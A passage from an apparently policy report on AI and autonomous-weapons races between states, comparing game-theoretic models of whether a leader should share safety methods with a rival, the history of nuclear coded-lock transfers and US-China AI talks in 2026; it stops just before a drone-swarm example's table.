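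The leader is willing to lose its lead partly because it expects the laggard to slow down after catching up. In one example, the leader starts at the safe limit with a small lead. It holds back from the start if it expects its rival to hold back later. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races immediately, because that is worth 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, slightly more than the 0.3396 from holding back until the rival catches up.

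Faster safety research makes pacing more likely. The condition is simplest when the danger doesn't depend on how far the leader is past the safe limit. Let *λ* be the yearly rate of disaster, and let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development. A firm's profit rises at a rate *α* as it develops at full speed, and falls at a rate *β* as its rival does. Of the two patterns, only racing can last if *λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and only pacing can last if *λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*. Between those limits, either can last.

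For example, let *α* be 20 per cent a year, *β* 10 per cent and *λ* 6 per cent.

| Speed of safety research (*g*) | Racing only if *λ* is below | Pacing only if *λ* is above | Result at *λ* = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 14% | Racing |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Either |
| 80% | 2% | 4% | Pacing |

In the middle case, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may still race if each expects the other to.

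Fast safety research removes the racing equilibrium in this example only because the danger is constant. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the safe limit. If it grows slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development, because the racing firms never get far past the safe limit and so have little reason to stop.

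In this model, helping only the laggard with safety, such as by giving it a method the leader already uses, would change nothing until the laggard caught up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Suppose safety research advances at half of full speed in the example above and the firms discount future profits at 15 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then imply that pacing can last only if each firm sees the other's new capabilities within about two years. A weapons programme could easily stay secret for longer.

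Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a harsher case in which a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither pushes the technology past a certain point. But if firms learn this only after a delay, or each suspects that the other will never stop, both may race until there is a disaster. Shorter delays do not always help, because when trust is moderate they can encourage each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

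A pause also uses up the leader's advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a leader six months ahead of a follower that initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader pauses, the follower has fewer new ideas to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would take only 4.4 months. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a leader with a modest lead could pause for months, rather than years, before losing it. Safety help that also sped up the follower would shorten that time.

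### What decides whether the leader hurries or pauses

The models differ in whether the competitors can watch each other and respond. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to developing more capable systems. Suppose safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive for all of them. If they kept to the same plans, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Instead, they raise the share they devote to capability from 50 to 61 per cent, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit and leaves the chance of catastrophe at 66 per cent.

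In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to better safety research by holding back, at least partly because each can see whether its rival does the same and speed up again if it doesn't. This pacing model seems the better guide when each side can see the other's progress and change course quickly, and the fixed-plan model when a leader has to commit to a weapons programme years ahead with little idea of what its rival is doing.

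It also matters whether the help speeds up the laggard. A faster testing programme lets the laggard field its weapon earlier, which puts pressure on the leader. A device that shuts down a malfunctioning weapon may prevent accidents without saving any time. Roussel and colleagues do not study safety help, but their equations can be used to estimate how a leader might respond when the help only prevents accidents. Suppose the leader's help halves the 15 per cent chance that the laggard causes a catastrophe if it races and wins, but does not make the laggard any faster.

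The table uses the earlier example from their model, with a gap of 0.2, and varies only the cost of a catastrophe.

| Cost of a catastrophe compared with the value of victory | Before help | After help | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races | Falls from 15% to 3% |
| 2 times | Leader pauses, laggard races | The same | Falls from 6% to 3% |
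| 5 times | Both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Rises from 0% to 3% |

When a catastrophe is 1.25 times as bad as victory is good, the leader races partly because it fears what would happen if an unsafe rival won. Once the rival is safer, the leader can pause. Helping the rival still backfires if both states were already pausing out of fear, because it makes the rival confident enough to race. The drop from 15 to 3 per cent is probably too optimistic, since a state in this model must either race or pause completely, while a real leader could respond with a small change in its safety standards.

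A leader that is far ahead may not need to respond at all. In the extended race game, with an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a gap of at least 0.75 can keep complete safety even after the laggard's cost is halved. A leader with a gap between 0.5 and 0.75 could keep complete safety before the help but not afterwards. Such a leader might expect to remain as cautious as before and be surprised by the pressure to take more risk.

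A government can resist that pressure by limiting how fast its own side develops the technology, but safety rules alone may not be enough. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. If American help made a rival more competitive, the accord would not stop those companies from speeding up in response.

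## Choosing which rival to help: the laggard, the leader or both

A government with a good safety method can give it to its rival, keep it for its own systems, share it with everyone or hold it back. An outside country on reasonable terms with both sides has much the same choice. In the extended race game, halving the laggard's safety cost raised the chance of disaster from 60 to 73 per cent, while halving the leader's reduced it to zero. This result favours helping the leader, but it doesn't settle the choice because the game assumes that the loser's system can't hurt anyone.

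### Two rules for who can cause a disaster

Jensen and colleagues work out whom to help under two different rules. In their model, each side buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A side's performance, *p*, is

*p* = *B* × (computing power spent on performance)^*β*,

and its safety, *s*, is

*s* = *A* × (computing power spent on safety)^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

*B* and *A* measure how productive the side is at each task, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra spending improves its results. *s* is the odds that the side's system avoids a disaster, so odds of 3 mean a 75 per cent chance of avoiding one. *θ* measures how steeply safety falls as performance rises. If *θ* is zero, better performance doesn't reduce safety. If it is 1, doubling performance halves *s*, and if it is 3, doubling performance divides *s* by eight.

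The two sides then compete, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined performance. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*d* to each side. Both also pay for their computing power. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these payoffs give an enmity of 1 / (1 + *d*).

Under the either-side rule, each system carries its own risk, and both must work safely to avoid a disaster. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster under the winner-only rule.

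Suppose the leader has a performance of 2 and a 25 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the laggard has a performance of 1 and a 33 per cent chance. The leader wins two times in three. The overall chance of disaster is 50 per cent under the either-side rule and 28 per cent under the winner-only rule. Now suppose the laggard receives a method that doubles its odds of avoiding a disaster, and neither side changes its behaviour. The laggard's risk falls to 20 per cent. The overall risk falls by 10 percentage points under the either-side rule, but by less than 5 under the winner-only rule, because the laggard usually loses.

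The rule also affects how much care the two sides take. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* starts with a race in which only the winner's safety affects the danger, then lets the loser's safety matter too. The more the loser's safety counts relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then a public good: each side bears the whole burden of its own precautions while its rival shares the benefit, so both tend to take too few.

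The either-side rule fits most military AI better, while the winner-only rule suits a race for one decisive system. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* falls between the two, because in that paper a laggard's safety starts to matter when the laggard takes the lead.

### Computing power for the stronger or the weaker side

Jensen and colleagues then consider a subsidy that makes computing power cheaper for one side. The recipient can spend it on performance as well as safety, so the results are only indirect evidence about giving a rival a testing method. A big enough subsidy to either side makes a disaster very unlikely, but a small one can make it more likely if the trade-off is steep.

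For smaller subsidies, the best recipient depends on the trade-off and on who can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues compare two sides that differ only in *B*, with the leader getting twice as much performance as the laggard from the same computing power. Under the either-side rule, helping the laggard is better when the trade-off is mild. Both sides are then willing to spend on safety, and subsidizing the leader would widen the gap and push the laggard to cut corners. When the trade-off is steep, helping the leader is better, because a larger lead reduces the pressure on it, while the laggard would still have good reason to skimp on safety even with a subsidy. When the trade-off is steeper still, subsidizing neither side is best in their example.

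Under the winner-only rule, helping the leader is better in nearly every case. The exception is a technology in which higher performance makes safety much easier to achieve (*θ* below −1).

Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically because the equations were too complicated to solve in general. They had a computer find the equilibrium for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. They call the results robust observations about the model, but the claims are not proven, and a combination they didn't test might behave differently.

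The paper's charts show which recipient is better, and the table uses a worked case to illustrate the size of the effects. Each figure is the chance of disaster once both sides have adjusted, calculated from the paper's equations under the either-side rule. The input values are invented: enmity is 0.5, *α* and *β* are both one half, *A* is 10, the normal price of computing power is 1, and *B* is 2 for the leader and 1 for the laggard. The paper has no equivalent of the last two rows, which replace the subsidy with a method that doubles *A*, the amount of safety the recipient gets from its computing power.

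| Help | No trade-off (*θ* = 0) | Moderate trade-off (*θ* = 1.5) | Steep trade-off (*θ* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 12.8% | 5.3% |
| Half-price computing for the leader | 38.4% | 12.5% | 5.5% |
| Half-price computing for the laggard | 38.0% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Half-price computing for both | 34.2% | 13.6% | 6.4% |
| Safety method for the leader | 35.2% | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Safety method for the laggard | 34.7% | 11.5% | 4.8% |

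Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the unit of performance is arbitrary. The risk falls from left to right mainly because a higher *θ* raises *s* at any given level of performance below 1, and both sides' performance is below 1 with these values.

Subsidies follow the pattern that Jensen and colleagues describe. Helping the laggard is slightly better than helping the leader when there is no trade-off, helping only the leader is best when the trade-off is moderate, and helping neither is best when it is steep. But the choice of recipient never changes the risk by more than about one percentage point. The kind of help matters far more. When the trade-off is moderate or steep, cheap computing power makes the laggard more dangerous, while a safety method makes it less dangerous.

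The laggard responds to the safety method by building a more powerful system. In the steep case, its own chance of causing a disaster falls from 1.9 to 1.4 per cent, but it would have fallen to about 0.9 per cent if the laggard had changed nothing. This risk compensation cancels a little under half of the safety benefit. In some of Stafford and colleagues' cases, it cancelled more than the entire benefit, probably because the laggard there can't adjust its performance gradually.

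Under the winner-only rule, again with no trade-off, the chance of disaster starts at 24 per cent. Half-price computing lowers it to 20 per cent if the leader gets it and to 22 or 23 per cent if the laggard does. Changing the rule therefore reverses which rival's discount lowers the risk more, even though the technology and the rivals stay the same.

In the steep case, the subsidy has to be very large to reduce the risk. Cutting the leader's price by 90 per cent still leaves the risk slightly higher than with no subsidy (5.4 against 5.3 per cent), while a 99 per cent cut lowers it to 4.7 per cent. Jensen and colleagues point out that even this reduction depends on the assumption that performance is valuable only for winning. A government that also wants a more powerful weapon for its own sake might spend the whole subsidy on performance.

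### The more cautious side

Results are mixed on whether to help the side that takes safety more seriously. Jensen and colleagues define caution either as believing that safety is hard to achieve or as believing that a disaster would do great harm.

Suppose both sides are equally good at safety, but one judges its difficulty correctly and the other thinks it is easier than it is. The overconfident side spends too little on safety. Under the winner-only rule, if the difference in beliefs is large enough, helping the cautious side is always better than helping its rival. When the difference is smaller, helping the cautious side often makes a disaster more likely. Under the either-side rule, even a large difference doesn't guarantee that the cautious side is the better one to help.

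The results are less intuitive when caution means fearing a disaster more. In one example under the either-side rule, one side thinks a disaster would be twice as costly as its rival does, and helping the less worried side is better at every level of the trade-off. The less worried side reacts strongly to competition, so if its cautious rival gets help, it sacrifices safety to keep up, and the cautious side may not be able to compensate for the lost safety. If the less worried side gets the help, it has less reason to hurry, and the cautious side won't sacrifice much safety to catch it. With other parameter values (safety ten times as productive and performance half as productive), helping the cautious side is better when the trade-off is steep.

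In this model, fearing a disaster less is the same as having higher enmity, so the more hostile side can sometimes be the better one to help. This was also true of the hostile laggard in the calculations based on Stafford and colleagues' model, but for a different reason. That laggard was already gambling and help made the gamble safer, whereas here help reduces the pressure to gamble. A government that wants to reward a responsible rival with cheap chips would need a better reason than the rival's good intentions.

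### A laggard with a dangerous programme of its own

None of this accounts for time. A laggard's programme may be nearly harmless today and very dangerous in two years, by which point the leader may have learned a lot about safety that it could pass on. Gan models this in a race between two countries towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind and learns about safety half as quickly as the leader does at full speed. Either country's programme can cause a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. In the main version of the model, both programmes stop being dangerous once either country finishes.

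The table shows where the danger comes from when the follower races and the leader chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable.

| Leader's spending on capability research | Catastrophe from the leader | Catastrophe from the follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| 0.85% | 13% | 59% | 72% |

In Gan's calculation, 2.5 per cent is the best constant share for a leader that wants to limit the combined risk without waiting too long or losing its lead. The combined risk falls to 57 per cent, of which 33 points come from the follower. If the leader slows down further, its own programme becomes safer but the combined risk rises again, because the follower has more time to reach dangerous levels of capability with its weaker safety knowledge. A leader that has already slowed down therefore has more to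 gain from a safer follower than from further restraint.

Gan also considers what would happen if the follower knew more about safety. In this case, Gan drops the assumption that one country's success ends the danger from the other. Both programmes run until they finish, which makes the total risk much higher.

| Leader's policy | Follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate | Follower learns at the leader's full-speed rate | Follower learns at half the rate and adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
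|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 99% | 94% | 94% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 94% | 62% | 47% |
| Slow development with a large safety programme | 90% | 51% | 35% |

In the last row, the leader spends 7.7 per cent of its computing power on capability and 25 per cent on safety. Sharing the leader's safety progress then cuts the chance of catastrophe from 90 to 35 per cent. If the leader races at full speed, sharing achieves almost nothing. The leader's own programme, which is the larger part of the problem, remains very dangerous, and the leader builds up less safety knowledge to share.

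These figures probably overstate the benefit of sharing safety knowledge, because the follower in this model keeps to a fixed path whatever it learns. A follower that did respond would move faster once it knew more about safety, which would reduce the benefit, as happens with the laggard in Jensen and colleagues' model.

### Sharing with both sides

Safety help could instead be part of a deal in which both countries pause development of more capable AI. Gan studies a pause during which each country continues its safety research, then adds a commitment that the follower will match the leader's safety programme. In a 36-month pause, the matched research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. It lowers the chance by a relative 22 per cent in a 12-month pause and 39 per cent in a 24-month one.

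Most of the reduction in risk comes from the pause, since the chance of catastrophe without one is 80 per cent. Matched research matters more in a version where AI takes twice as long to develop. A 36-month pause then leaves a risk of 10.3 per cent, nearly all of it from the follower, and matched research lowers the total to 1.5 per cent.

Matching also helps the agreement last. Both countries keep adding computing power during a pause, so cheating becomes more tempting. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that waited two years would need less than six. Deterring cheating takes more and more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the pause is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after about 19 months. Matched safety research makes the pause more valuable to both countries, so they are willing to pay for monitoring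 until about month 25.

All these inputs are illustrative. The 75 per cent risk that Gan assigns to a single country developing at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The follower's slower safety learning and the values that the two governments place on winning and surviving are assumptions. The low figures for mutual pauses also assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If both programmes run to completion, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent instead of 7. The model is much more useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk than for predicting how large the risk would be.

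A more radical option is for all rivals to share their capability research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers AI companies that publish every discovery about capability as soon as they make it. In the model, no company can get ahead by hurrying, and each company's research makes every system more dangerous, including its own, so the companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real companies publish late, keep some work private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they do publish. The conditions for this result look very hard to meet between two hostile states. The result also depends on sharing capability research, because publishing only safety methods would leave the incentive to get ahead unchanged.

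### Help in exchange for leaving the race

The help discussed so far comes with no conditions. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building bombs. About 40 countries could have developed nuclear weapons, and nine have. The treaty helped keep the number down, but so did other things, including the protection of nuclear-armed allies.

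Paying the laggard to stay out of the race doesn't work well, whether the leader pays once or in instalments. If the leader pays once, the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat, and the laggard, expecting this, won't agree to the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that this bargain can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

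Whether the leader and the laggard can strike a bargain depends on how far apart they are. When ordinary advances in the technology bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade the laggard to agree if the laggard is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and the final prize is very valuable, the gap has to be neither too large nor too small, because a distant laggard can't force the leader to offer anything and a close one would rather try to win.

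Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety, although they expect that a laggard outside the race would put less pressure on the leader to cut corners. For military AI, the main drawback of the deal is that the leader has to share capability with the laggard. If the deal collapses, the leader faces a rival that knows more than before and may no longer be too weak to gamble. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have similarly complained that civilian nuclear assistance helped to spread weapons technology.

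### What outside countries might do

Stafford and colleagues also discuss what other countries could do about a dangerous laggard. In their example, hostility is growing between the United States and China, one of them leads in some kind of autonomous weapon, and the other is ready to field its best version before learning how to control it. Other countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, so that it could compete without being reckless, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up.

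The model supports helping either the laggard or the leader, at least in theory. In the hostile race, letting the laggard draw level cut the chance of disaster from 41 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the leader reaches the top level of knowledge, it wins with no risk of disaster. But help that stops partway could be worse than none, because a weak laggard can become more reckless as it improves. An outside country would have to know which kind of laggard it was dealing with and be able to provide all the help needed.

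Gan offers some support for widening the lead. If better security halved the rate at which the follower copies the leader's ideas, a leader that paused and continued its safety research could stay ahead for about 15 months instead of 12. Taking the longer pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 per cent. This assumes the leader uses the extra time to be careful, which an outside country can't guarantee.

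Helping everyone to catch up may be the wrong aim when more than two states are racing. When Stafford and colleagues add a third state, a three-way tie is safest if enmity is high and the laggards' existing technology works well, and a single leader is safest if enmity is low or that technology works poorly. Between these extremes, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest arrangement. When there are many developers, who influences whom may also matter. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races among 100 or more developers and found less unsafe behaviour when a few of them had far more connections than the rest. They suggest concentrating regulation on an influential minority. That might work in an industry, but a race between two governments has no such minority.

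Stafford and colleagues warn against turning their results into a general policy of closing or widening gaps. Institutions that build trust might do more good, as might rewards and penalties that lead both sides to avoid a risky technology. They see the model mainly as a way to spot the dangerous moments in a race, when governments should consider all their options. Their caution about gaps is sensible, because reducing enmity never raises the risk in their model, while changing the gap can raise or lower it.

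### Matching the help to the race

The table below combines these results with the earlier ones on how each side responds. For the leader's government, "leader" means using the method on its own systems first. The rows come from different models, so they are only starting points for a judgement, and a real race may fit two of them. When two rows conflict, the choice should usually depend on who can cause the disaster, because a laggard whose accidents can reach everyone is worth making safer even if it is certain to lose. If the laggard's intentions are unclear, the safest help to give is a method that prevents accidents without making its weapons faster or more likely to succeed.

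| Enmity | Laggard's capability | Who can cause a disaster | Safety-performance trade-off | Kind and size of help | Whom to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Has some chance of winning now and is already gambling | Either side | Any | Safety method of any size | Laggard or both |
| Low or moderate | Has some chance of winning now but is holding back | Either side | Steep enough to deter it | Small safety improvement | Leader; wait before helping the laggard |
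| Low or moderate | Has some chance of winning now but is holding back | Either side | Steep enough to deter it | Improvement that removes most of the risk | Laggard or both |
| Any | Too weak to win even by cutting corners | Either side | Any | Anything that also adds capability | Leader, unless the help can bring the laggard level |
| Below 1 | Close behind, and the better system nearly always wins | Only the winner | Any | Modest cut in safety cost | Leader or both, but not the laggard alone |
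| Below 1 | Close behind, and luck plays a large part | Only the winner | Any | Modest cut in safety cost | Leader or both first; helping the laggard alone also works |
| Moderate | Weaker but still competing | Either side | None or mild | Modest supply of computing power | Laggard or both |
| Moderate | Weaker but still competing | Either side | Moderate | Modest supply of computing power | Leader |
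| Moderate | Weaker but still competing | Either side | Steep | Modest supply of computing power | Nobody |

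## Choosing which assurance methods to hand over, and checking the result

A government that decides to help a laggard also has to choose which assurance methods to share. A coded lock, better target recognition and a set of test procedures can have very different effects on which weapons the laggard fields and when.

### What a method does for the recipient

The most useful help reduces the danger of a weapon the recipient was going to field anyway. A launch lock stops a junior officer from firing a missile without orders. An abort control, which recalls or disables a weapon after launch, can stop an attack on the wrong target. Neither makes the weapon faster or more accurate.

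Other help improves a weapon that the recipient had held back, making it good enough to field. Improved target recognition is the clearest example, because it can remove a careful military's main objection to letting a drone attack on its own.

Help can also free staff and computing power for work on performance. Suppose a laggard has 200 engineers working on a weapon, with 120 on performance and 80 on testing. With foreign test procedures and verification tools (software that checks a design against a stated requirement), 40 engineers can do the same testing. If the other 40 move to performance, that team grows to 160. The weapon becomes more capable, but the laggard tests it no more thoroughly than before.

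One method can have any of these effects, depending on who receives it.

| Method | If the recipient was going to field the weapon anyway | If the recipient was holding it back | Effect on the recipient's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch lock | Fewer unauthorised launches | Leaders who feared losing control may send the weapon to front-line units | Little |
| Abort control | Fewer accidents after launch | A known fault may start to seem tolerable | Little |
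| Better target recognition | Fewer wrong targets and more right ones | A main reason for waiting disappears | Frees engineers who were working on the same fault |
| Test procedures | Reveal faults in time to fix them | Bad results justify more delay, good ones justify fielding | Replace tests the recipient would have designed itself |
| Verification tools | Catch design errors before use | Cautious commanders may get the proof they wanted | Save months of checking by hand |

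Before handing anything over, the leader should therefore find out why the laggard hasn't fielded the weapon yet. If its generals are afraid of an accident, a safety method may be all they need to field it. If the laggard is short of batteries or trained crews, the method probably won't speed up deployment.

Even a launch lock can encourage bolder deployment. A ruler who fears a coup might keep nuclear warheads in a central store under trusted guards. If the warheads have locks, the ruler can send them to missile units, where they are quicker to use but more exposed to theft or attack.

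### Coded locks and nuclear rivals

The United States developed permissive action links, the coded locks described earlier, because it was worried about its own weapons. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, some guarded by a single American sentry. They doubted that this was safe or even legal. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

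In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan, hoping that the Soviet Union would do something similar. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* explains that the United States was able to share the basic designs because both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The paper draws on Jeffrey Ding's study of safety transfers between nuclear rivals.

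Later locks were harder to share because engineers built them deep into the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them. Explaining the lock therefore meant explaining part of the warhead. In the 1990s the Clinton administration refused to share the technology with China. Ding attributes much of the difference between such cases to complexity. A rival can copy a simple device from a general description, but a complex one requires practical know-how, which engineers pass on by working together. That is difficult if the two countries' experts hardly know each other.

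Pakistan got a different kind of help. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent about $100 million on a secret programme to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The programme, which the *New York Times* revealed in 2007, paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. Some American officials also wanted to offer coded locks, but others feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American warheads. Pakistan suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off-switch, and it developed its own locks.

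It is hard to show that any of this help made the recipients bolder. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union usually stored warheads apart from its long-range missiles. By the end of the decade it kept many of them on missiles in silos, ready for launch, and its stockpile had more than tripled. Locks may have made Soviet leaders more comfortable with this. But the build-up would very probably have happened anyway, because the Cuban crisis had shown how far behind the country was, and new missiles could stay fuelled for long periods, which made it practical to keep them ready.

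Pakistan's arsenal grew from a few dozen warheads in 2001 to about 170 by 2023. In 2011 it tested Nasr, a short-range missile for use against an invading army. Such weapons are riskier because commanders may have to keep them close to the fighting. India's much stronger army and its plans for a rapid attack are the more likely cause, although the timing also fits the worry about bolder deployment. Guards and goggles would not have made Nasr much safer to use. The American money could have freed some of Pakistan's own for weapons, but $100 million over several years is small compared with the cost of a nuclear programme.

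The better example of risk compensation comes from the United States. The locks addressed some objections to keeping nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, and the aircraft stayed on alert. The number of American warheads in Europe more than doubled during the 1960s, to about 7,000. The increase had begun before the locks arrived, so they didn't cause it, but they made it easier to justify.

None of these cases shows a rival becoming reckless because it had received a safety method. But they are weak evidence that help is harmless, since there were few transfers and none included the most sensitive technology. Most of the help rivals received also protected a weapon without improving it, so these cases offer little reassurance to a leader handing over better target recognition, which does improve a weapon.

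### What rivals can share without passing on capability

Keeping safety separate from capability is harder with AI than with locks. For example, developers often train a language model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make it both safer and more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines which kinds of safety research rivals could work on together despite this overlap. It covers four dangers: the work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than the helper, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

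| Area of work | Example | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security, or a rival builds in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one | A state steers the standard to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or a joint computing cluster | A rival uses it to build more capable systems |
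| Evaluations | Measuring what a model can do | A rival learns how to get better performance from its own models |

The paper describes verification mechanisms and protocols as easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but it doesn't rule out work on any of them. Evaluations are a problem because testers try to find the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. A test procedure for a weapon could pass on similar ways to improve performance.

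Rivals might have more success working together on ways to evaluate monitoring and control systems. According to the paper, this doesn't seem to carry the same risks as evaluating the models directly. That is encouraging for abort controls, since engineers can test whether a control works without learning everything about the weapon it stops.

These judgements are about what a method gives away, but a method that passes on no capability can still embolden a rival. Suppose a verification tool can prove that a drone will never leave its assigned area. The tool reveals little about anyone's AI, but it might be what a cautious general needs before approving the drone. The paper also describes existing methods of proof as badly underdeveloped for complex autonomous agents, so the general might trust a proof that doesn't hold on a battlefield.

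Other researchers disagree about how technical the help should be. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of coded locks but suggests that it may be safer to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting with China than technical matters. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a modest exchange of technical best practices on topics such as cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and AI reliability failures. They would keep export controls and access to American models out of the talks.

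Two countries can sensibly discuss the reliability of chatbots, but they need to take much more care when discussing the reliability of weapons, because unreliability is one of the main reasons a military keeps an autonomous weapon out of service. RAND's approach seems the safer start with a rival whose intentions are unclear, but reporting rules alone won't stop a malfunctioning weapon.

Stafford and Trager propose a bargain that would go further, in which the leader shares knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint. The leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or release particular discoveries on a schedule. Because the leader would already have tested the technology, the laggard could avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear assistance was an important factor in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to do without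 nuclear weapons.

Either side might cheat. Stafford and Trager point out that a leader can hide a discovery only if it doesn't turn it into a commercial product, which gives it a reason to be honest. That reason is weaker for military AI, because a government can keep a weapon secret until it needs it. A schedule would still be useful for a smaller bargain that covered only safety. The leader could release each method after the laggard had kept a promise, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear bases.

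### What the United States and China have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about incidents. None of their public announcements committed either country to giving the other a safety method.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, and that November their presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Geneva talks stalled. MacCarthy and Schonander want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue on AI, but the American government did not immediately issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

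China and the US held the first meeting of their new AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they scheduled another round for November and agreed to open the incident channel. They also planned to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

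U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the U.S.-China dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of mid-November, public statements did not include who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

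The agreement that bears most directly on weapons came out of a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. For example, if one officer approves an attack by 500 drones, it is unclear whether anyone must also approve each target.

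The two governments are still competing hard. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government trying to stay ahead is unlikely to give its rival anything that improves performance.

The contacts that might make later help possible have weakened. In 2016 the United States and China opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. If RAND is right that such contacts can be critical to later cooperation, the meetings are worth continuing even if neither country hands anything over.

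### Choosing help for a drone swarm

Suppose a laggard has a swarm of 500 drones that can find and attack air defences without a person approving each target. It has flown the swarm in exercises but has not sent it to an operational unit. The leader fears that, in a crisis, the drones will mistake one of its early-warning radars for an ordinary air-defence radar. Early-warning radars watch for nuclear missiles, so an attack on one might look like the start of a nuclear war. Both countries would suffer from the mistake, even if the laggard had no chance of winning the wider race.

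The leader's analysts begin by asking why the laggard is waiting. It extended its trials twice after drones attacked the wrong targets, which suggests that its generals are worried about accidents. But it has also formed a unit to operate the swarm, so it may be about to field the swarm anyway. The analysts think there is a 40 per cent chance that the laggard's enmity is 0.8 and a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.6. They estimate that using the swarm would have a 5 per cent chance of winning the crisis and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

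The table uses invented numbers and applies the earlier one-shot condition for gambling, in which the laggard expects to lose the crisis if it doesn't act. The last column is the analysts' overall estimate of the risk, given that they don't know which laggard they face.

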